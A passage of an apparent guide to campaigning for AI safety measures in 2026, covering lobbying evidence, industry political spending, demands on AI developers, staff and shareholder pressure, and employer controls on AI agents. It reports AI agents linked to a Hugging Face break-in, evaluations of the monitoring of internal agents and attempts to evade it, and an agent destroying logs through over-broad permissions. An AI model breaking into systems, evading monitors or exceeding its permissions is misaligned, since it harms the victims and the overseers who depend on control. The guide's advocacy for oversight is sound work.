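The minister can say yes, say no or offer something smaller, and each answer is easy to record. Lobbyists should record "We support this in principle" as a no until it comes with a date. The exercise would pay for itself if it removed 0.6 per cent of the expected loss of £100 million a year from the hypothetical payments attack used earlier.

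### What research shows about influence

The best evidence on lobbying comes from the United States and concerns subjects other than AI. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 2,221 advocates on 214 "sides", each a group with a shared policy goal. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy within four years. Policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, so a campaign that gives up after two years may be stopping too early.

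Money did little to guarantee success, partly because both sides often had plenty of it. According to a review from the Cato Institute, about 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials, so a campaign's most useful ally may already work in the department it is lobbying.

A campaign for an AI exercise shouldn't assume it has a 40 per cent chance of success. The figure counts every policy change, whether or not lobbying caused it. Every issue in the sample already had lobbyists working on it, and many involved bigger changes than a yearly exercise. The result is also a poor guide to Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change policy if it wants to.

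In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donations help people get a meeting. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Eight of the 64 offices told about the donations (12.5 per cent) made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 3 of the 127 others (2.4 per cent). The comparison is therefore based on only eleven meetings.

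The visitors were ordinary people rather than famous donors, and the Scholars Strategy Network (2016) summary suggests that big donors would get meetings even more easily. But because the experiment ended with the meeting, it can't show whether donors change policy, or whether an AI company's millions have more influence than a volunteer's expertise.

Daniel Bergan's field experiments tested whether lobbying changes how legislators vote. In New Hampshire, Bergan arranged for a random group of state legislators to receive emails supporting a smoke-free workplace bill, and found that the emails increased support for it. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which of 148 state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points, though with so few legislators, the true effect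 could be a good deal smaller or larger.

These results are encouraging for volunteers, but both campaigns involved a bill that was close to a vote in a state legislature. The results don't show how a member of Congress would respond to calls about AI while a well-funded industry lobbied the other way. They are even less informative about how a minister would decide whether to hold an exercise, which doesn't require a vote.

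### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three publicly supported the group's campaign, which acknowledged an extinction risk from AI and called for rules on the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

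ControlAI can take credit for many of those signatures, since politicians rarely endorse a campaign they haven't heard of. But politicians who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, so one in three is probably too high for Parliament as a whole. The roughly 25 MPs briefed made up less than 4 per cent of the House of Commons.

The evidence that the briefings changed policy is much weaker. ControlAI wanted an independent regulator and a licensing system for frontier AI, and Parliament has created neither. The government promised in October 2026 to look at loss of control, but it did so after the Hugging Face break-in, which is a more obvious cause. Crediting ControlAI with a later step, such as the amendment on emergency shutdowns, would require evidence that it influenced the sponsors and that they wouldn't have acted anyway.

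Before the 2024 election, Labour pledged to put what is now the AI Security Institute on a legal footing. ControlAI made good use of this pledge, since it could ask Labour politicians to keep their word. The pledge remains worth quoting because the institute still can't demand access to a model.

### The Senate in September 2026

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a federal AI safety bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far the bill should go.

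Agreement mattered because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. There was also little time. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson didn't intend to act on AI before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill to assess AI systems.

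On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), made three requests:

- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should have to test advanced models.
- States should remain free to go further than federal law.

The coalition was broad and included the Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. Its requests were clear enough for a senator to compare with a draft bill, though the signatories gave no costs and named no agency. They sent the letter late, on the same day that Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone.

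The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The disagreement began several days before the letter. The letter may have encouraged some senators to hold out for stronger terms, but there's no public evidence either way. It may be useful for longer as a list of groups that have agreed on a common position.

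### The House AI safety caucus

On 19 November, 26 members of the House of Representatives launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a group of lawmakers with a common interest, and it can't pass bills or spend public money. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that this one plans to promote bipartisan legislation and to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents.

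Seven of the founders are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. The co-chairs are George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, and Beyer and Moran already have AI bills of their own. The caucus is useful to someone lobbying Congress mainly as a list of offices that may agree to a meeting, and its promised briefings would be a natural place to propose an exercise.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. The caucus's 26 founders are only 6 per cent of the House, and it's too early to say whether the caucus will change any votes.

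### What the AI industry spent in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as data centres, so they don't show how much the companies spent on lobbying about safety rules or whether the companies supported or opposed them.

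The election money is easier to sort into sides. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. There were two main networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
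| Aim | Light regulation, with one national standard overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Large backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25m) | Anthropic, and Dario Amodei ($1m) |
| New York, 12th District primary | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15m for Bores |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m with a linked group for Darline Graham, who lost | |
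| Florida, 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, who won | About $857,000 for Scott Singer, who lost |
| Montana, 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint, who lost | |
| Nebraska, Senate | | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, who won |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

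Neither side has many clear results to show for its spending. Public First backed Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and outspent Leading the Future nearly two to one, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending didn't elect an opponent of regulation. In South Carolina the money itself became an issue, with Graham's opponent calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

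We can't tell from these races what would have happened without the spending. Most Republicans the two networks backed in close races lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined a cryptocurrency network that claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Super PACs can also influence politicians they never fund, since a senator who fears a $10 million campaign against them may stay quiet about AI.

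### Registration rules and charity limits

US law doesn't require unpaid constituents to register before contacting their representatives. An organisation that lobbies the federal government through its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and at least one employee both makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that employer on lobbying. Registered organisations report their spending every quarter. States have their own rules.

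American charities can lobby up to a limit. Many choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that, with total lobbying spending capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million could use $175,000 for lobbying, of which it could spend at most $43,750 on urging the public to contact lawmakers.

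The spending limit on lobbying by charities covers attempts to influence legislation. Asking an agency to run an exercise from existing funds usually doesn't count towards the limit, but asking Congress to pay for one does. Charities can never support or oppose a candidate. Groups that want to lobby beyond the limit often set up a separate "social welfare" organisation, which has no such limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. This is probably why several signatories of the Senate letter have "Action" in their names.

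The UK's register is narrower, covering consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients, so a charity's or company's own staff don't have to register. Scotland's separate register includes many in-house lobbyists. Charities in England and Wales can campaign to change law or policy if doing so serves their charitable purpose, but they can't exist for a political purpose or support a party. Groups that spend heavily on campaigning before a general election may also have to register with the Electoral Commission.

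### Common failures

Politicians can easily agree to a vague request and then ignore it, and an impossible request has much the same result. PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying* sensibly advises campaigners to find out whom a politician listens to and to stay in touch after a meeting, but it also tells them to ask for a global treaty to pause AI training, which no minister can deliver alone. A campaigner who wants a treaty could ask a minister for something smaller, such as a study of how inspectors would verify compliance.

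Exaggerated claims are open to rebuttal, even when the true story is alarming. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but an opponent could point to Public First's $15 million for Bores. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers comes from an early account that METR has since corrected. It's safer to name the source of a strong claim. ControlAI showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, which included the heads of leading AI companies, so that they didn't have to rely on ControlAI's word.

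Support from one party can disappear at the next election, and in the US Senate it is rarely enough to pass a bill. A campaign can ask members of different parties to support the same request for different reasons, such as national security, reliable hospitals or value for money. ControlAI found that politicians' backgrounds affected the conversation more than their party did. A former regulator or engineer from an opposing party may therefore be a better first contact than an ally who knows nothing about the subject.

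A good request can fail because it comes too late. The Treasury announced its AI security money on 24 October, and anyone who first asked for a share in November would have had to persuade officials to reopen an agreed list. A cheap exercise may still fit within an existing budget, but the time to speak to officials about anything larger is while they are drafting their own bids, usually months before a minister announces anything.

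## What to ask of AI companies and how staff and investors press for it

The first people who could have acted on the warning signs of May 2026 were OpenAI's own staff, but those who led the repair of the internal system didn't understand the agents' messages. A frontier safety policy sets out what a developer promises to do. Staff still need money, time and authority to do it, and six measures are worth asking a developer to fund:

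| Measure | Evidence that it exists |
|---|---|
| An incident team that can stop a training run or test | Written authority for the person on duty, and dated records of practice stops |
| Monitoring of the company's own AI agents | The share of agent activity covered, and the results of attempts to evade the monitors |
| Outside evaluators with real access | A contract that lets them publish criticism, and a list of what the company withheld |
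| Protected reporting to the board | The written procedure, the exit agreements, and the number of reports that reached directors |
| Security for model weights | The results of an outside team's attempt to steal them, and the number of people who can copy them |
| A disclosed safety budget | Yearly spending on staff and computing, with a fixed definition of "safety" |

### Stopping and watching the company's own systems

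The hard part of setting up an incident team is giving it the authority to stop a training run. If a run costs $2 million a day, stopping it for six hours wastes $500,000, and an engineer who has to justify that to an executive will probably wait for more evidence. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone who stops a run in good faith. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. In the most convincing rehearsal, the person on duty stops a real run without asking anyone, and the company records how long it takes.

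OpenAI has shown that it can withdraw a model from its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. Staff built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, which suggests that a company can handle one model carefully and still miss what another is doing.

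OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents is the clearest recent example of practice changing after an outside review. On 22 October, METR reported weaknesses in the monitoring system. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system with human responders, which covered more of the company's training and testing than in July.

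OpenAI had already announced more monitoring on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of its reasons. The break-in, rather than the review, therefore probably explains most of the expansion, unless METR had shared its findings privately by then. The review more likely led to the particular repairs, since OpenAI might not have known about those weaknesses otherwise. Anyone asking for such a review should also ask for a second visit to test the repairs.

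### Evaluators, directors and money

In November OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The arrangements rightly cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The important detail is who has the final say when the company objects to something an evaluator wants to publish. When METR reported on Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could redact the evidence that METR found most informative.

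Protected reporting matters most when a manager is part of the problem. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to let certain staff report dangers anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update, and generally share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. A campaigner can ask for the same procedure to cover every employee and contractor, and for a yearly count of how many reports led to a change. A count of zero could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel.

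Securing model weights limits what a thief or a rogue agent can take. If someone copies the weights, the developer can no longer switch the model off everywhere. In 2024, researchers at RAND described five levels of weight security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the most capable states' best-resourced operations. The researchers thought the highest level would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer can say which level it has reached and who checked, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

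An AI company can easily promise a safety budget and then fail to deliver it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Press reports that month, based on people familiar with the work, said that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

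In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Altman gave no figure, so the share could be 2 per cent of the company's computing or 20 per cent, and nobody outside can check next year whether it has shrunk. A useful disclosure would include both the amount promised and the amount used.

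### Raising a concern inside the company

Raising a concern privately is usually the first step, because colleagues can fix a fault quickly and the employee takes less risk. The message should state what the employee saw, which internal rule it breaks, what should change and by when. For example, "The monitor was off during last week's hacking tests, and it should be on before Monday's" gives a director a specific decision to make, unlike "Our safety culture is weak."

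Nobody can measure how often staff complaints succeed, since the successful ones rarely become public. Failures are better known. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company called the memo a major reason. OpenAI denies that the security concerns led to the dismissal and accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. The case at least shows that being able to reach directors does not protect an employee from dismissal.

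### Open letters and refusal of work

When a company changes course after a staff campaign, the campaign may not be the reason. It helps to check whether the company had decided to change before the campaign began, and what else happened that month.

Google's retreat from Project Maven is the strongest example of staff pressure working. In 2018 about 4,000 employees, nearly one in twenty, signed a letter against the project, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The head of Google's cloud business reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google had expected the contract to grow, so it would have had little reason to give it up without the protest.

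The same year, a small group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military work, and managers reportedly postponed the feature. Very few people can succeed with a refusal like this if the project can't proceed without their skills.

Google's staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. A campaign that wins a voluntary promise should therefore expect to defend it for years.

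A similar letter failed in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to also refuse, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, a strategy that works only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reported that the administration cancelled Anthropic's contract and OpenAI took it over.

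When Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a statement supporting the company within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite*. Courts have since ruled both ways on the designation. Knowing where a rival's employees stand is evidently not enough if its executives want the contract.

The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signatories, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies for four things:

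- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

Vox reported on OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in mid-May, and within a week the company had told former staff that it would release most of them from their promises not to criticise it. People sometimes credit this letter with the change, but it didn't come out until 4 June. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement and the press coverage are much better explanations. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in line with the letter's second request, but by then several US senators had also questioned the company about its treatment of whistleblowers.

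### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Executives as well as ordinary staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

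The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. This request was narrower than many headlines suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, with a neutral party to check that every company was following the same rules.

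In a company statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI backed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI agreed. The White House accord that followed placed no limit on the speed of progress. The international effort the signatories asked for had not begun by early December.

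The letter probably made it easier for executives to say such things in public, since more than a thousand of their own staff had already agreed. OpenAI's pause in training can't be credited to the letter, because Altman said the break-in had forced it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also put little pressure on the companies, because it contained no demands on them. Staff who want more from an executive who signed could ask for something the company can do alone, such as publishing what share of its AI research is automated.

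### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon's complaint was that their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. Researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be making that decision alone.

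Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. This reply may have been as damaging as the resignation, because it came from a senior employee who was staying.

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On 10 September, people familiar with the Senate talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bipartisan safety bill under negotiation.

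That is unusually direct evidence of influence, but it comes from anonymous sources who wanted the bill to look urgent. Sources also said senators might introduce it the following week, so some of the work had probably started before Coxon resigned. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI was emailing congressional offices on 9 September to ask for safety legislation, and that Senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act. A reasonable reading is that the break-in made senators receptive and the resignation gave them an occasion to act.

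The talks had stalled by the end of the month anyway. At Anthropic, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, which included the promise to give outside evaluators embedded access, four days after Coxon left. The timing suggests that Coxon's departure may have prompted the essay, but Amodei had signed the July letter and might have written the essay regardless.

Campaigners tend to forget that when a worried employee resigns, the company loses someone who would have objected in the next meeting. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will object less. Staff may have more leverage when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and many stood to gain from a planned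 share sale. No safety campaign has drawn support from close to that share of a company's staff.

### Risks to employees

Signing a letter is less risky for employees than disrupting work, but both carry risk. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted colleagues, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only watched. US labour law protects most non-managers who act together over their pay and conditions, but it may not cover a protest about what the company sells, and whistleblower law also has gaps.

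An employee may also lose unvested shares, or have trouble finding work at the few other companies that train frontier models. A worker on a US H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or change immigration status. Employees should therefore see their own lawyer before they resign, sign anything or copy anything. The company's lawyers represent the company, and taking confidential files home can give it a valid reason to dismiss an employee, even one with a strong complaint.

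### Shareholders and customers

Investors can put a request to a vote at a public company's annual meeting. Under the current US rule, someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can usually submit a proposal. The vote normally doesn't bind the company, but directors may negotiate to avoid reporting that a third of shareholders opposed them.

Shareholder proposals about AI have won substantial minorities of the vote. In 2024, requests for a report on the company's use of AI got about 37 per cent at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix. In June 2026, Walmart's investors rejected a proposal for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being, according to ARY News' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). All three proposals concerned how a company uses AI, so they are only a rough guide to how investors would vote on preparing for an emergency.

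*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026. *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47 per cent in a year. If the weakest proposals were the ones that disappeared, average support would rise even if investors had not become more sympathetic.

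At some companies, a shareholder proposal can't pass if the founders oppose it. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion across all their holdings pressed Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2026 to explain how it monitors governments' use of its AI. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half the votes. If they cast 51 per cent of the votes against a proposal and it got 27.9 per cent overall, about 57 per cent of the other votes would have been in favour. Campaigners should ask for the level of support among non-founder votes, because it shows what independent investors think.

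A proposal asking AI companies to disclose a safety budget could follow one that investors have already written. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, has asked Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report the return on their AI investments, and safety spending is part of the same accounts.

Investors may not be able to rely on shareholder proposals for long. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed abolishing the rule that gives investors access to the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve that access through 2027, after a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, filed a proposal asking for it. The rule doesn't cover private companies, whose investors have to negotiate safety terms when they invest. Anthropic was still preparing its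 public share sale in November, so its early investors could ask for such terms, but later shareholders won't be able to.

Customers can negotiate too. A hospital group could require its AI supplier to report any incident involving the model within 24 hours, and reserve the right to end the contract without penalty if the supplier doesn't. One customer has limited power, since a $50 million contract is only 0.5 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion. Governments buy more, but they don't always want more caution, and the Pentagon used its contract with Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions.

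### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

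The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. To win, the plaintiffs will probably need to prove an actual agreement, and US courts generally require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike or praised the same idea. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which is difficult if no company has delayed a product because of the alleged deal.

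The suit could still discourage cooperation long before a judge rules. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. Hawley told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer not to talk to a rival about a risky training run, even about its timing.

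Most of the measures staff and investors can request avoid this problem, because a company can staff an incident team or publish a safety budget on its own. Warning rivals about a fault in a test should also carry less legal risk than agreeing on a pace, since it doesn't restrict what anybody sells. Campaigners who want all developers to slow down together should take that request to the government rather than broker a private deal between the companies.

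## What to ask of other employers

A hospital, bank, council or manufacturer that only uses AI can't make the underlying model safer, but it can decide what the model has access to, who may switch it off, and what happens to staff whose work it takes over. Many employers have made little progress on this. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

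### Controls on the AI systems

The basic request is a list of every AI system the employer uses, including tools that staff signed up for themselves. Each entry should name an owner, the supplier, the data the system can read and the actions it can take.

Permissions need the most attention. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, describes an agent that installs software updates and can change files anywhere on the company's devices. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both, destroying records that would help the company trace an attack.

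The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many employers will find that too strict, but they can still limit individual actions. An agent might issue refunds of up to $50 without approval and pass larger ones to a person. Jackson also recommends rate limits, such as a maximum number of orders per hour, so that an agent can't mistakenly order thousands of parts when only one is needed.

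An off switch for an AI agent has to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys as well as close the chat window, or tasks already under way may continue. The person on duty needs permission to use the switch, and should practise using it at a weekend, when the supplier's help desk may be shut.

After an agent is switched off, people have to do its work by hand. An employer may need this fallback even if its own agent behaves perfectly. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers lost access through no fault of their own. The fallback should therefore not rely on the agent's supplier.

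Three other measures cost mostly staff time:

- **Faster patching.** The employer sets a deadline of a few days for fixing weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, and tries each repair on a few machines first.
- **Supplier clauses.** Besides reporting incidents, the supplier gives notice before it changes the model, keeps the previous version available for a time and hands over records after a failure.
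- **An AI section in the incident plan.** It says who can stop each system, who tells customers, and which AI model staff may use to analyse an attack if commercial ones refuse, as they did for Hugging Face.

### What the NIST and ISO standards add

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against it. It groups the work under govern (assigning responsibility), map (working out where the organisation uses AI and whom that could harm), measure (testing the systems) and manage (dealing with the most important risks). Its recommended outcomes include an inventory of AI systems, a way to deactivate one that doesn't work as intended, and contingency plans for failures at suppliers.

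Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To qualify, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor then checks this management system, usually with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between.

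A certificate doesn't prove that any particular AI system is safe or accurate. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a bank could certify one department and leave out the AI agent that moves money. It can also omit some of the standard's listed controls if it gives a reason. A supplier's certificate gives little information about how a customer has set up the product. Employees can ask to see the certificate's scope and the list of omitted controls.

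### A three-day failure at a 400-person firm

An American online retailer with 400 staff uses an AI agent to answer 200 customer enquiries an hour, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. On Monday, after the supplier's overnight update, the agent starts approving refunds it should refuse. The supplier can't repair it until Wednesday evening. All of this is invented, including the costs. The first 48 hours might go like this:

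| Time | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | An alarm for unusual refunds alerts the duty manager, who switches the agent off. | Nobody notices. |
| Monday, 9.30 a.m. | Sixteen trained staff from other teams start answering customers. | The agent is still approving refunds. |
| Monday afternoon | The firm saves the agent's records and calls the supplier and insurer. | Customers tell one another that refunds are easy to get. |
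| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The supplier identifies the faulty update. | The finance team spots the refunds but doesn't know who can stop the agent. |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | Staff contact customers who received wrong refunds. | The supplier cuts the agent off, and untrained staff start answering customers. |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Staff prepare tests for the repaired agent. | Staff have a growing backlog, and outside specialists are still looking for the cause. |

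The costs over the full three days are:

| Illustrative cost | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds, at $8,000 an hour | $8,000 (1 hour) | $120,000 (15 hours) |
| Enquiries that staff answer, at $8 each | $36,000 (4,500) | $8,000 (1,000) |
| Enquiries nobody answers, at $20 of lost profit each | $26,000 (1,300) | $40,000 (2,000) |
| Technical help | $10,000 | $32,000 |
| **Total** | **$80,000** | **$200,000** |

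The $8 is within the $2 to $10 per human-handled call given in *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. At $30,000 a year, the plan pays for itself only if such a failure happens at least once every four years. A finance director who expects only one a decade would be right to refuse.

A smaller request might still succeed. Suppose the alarm and the off switch alone cost $5,000 a year. The firm would avoid most of the wrong refunds, but its untrained staff would leave about 3,900 enquiries unanswered, so the saving per failure would fall from $120,000 to about $67,000. That would still cover the cost if the agent failed once in 13 years. Trained backup staff are harder to justify for a retailer than for a hospital, where an unanswered enquiry could come from someone who is seriously ill.

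### The evidence on job losses

An employer can move trained people onto the phones only if it still employs some. The LessWrong essay mentions a few well-known companies that dismissed their call-centre workers and soon rehired them. It is much less clear how many jobs AI has permanently removed.

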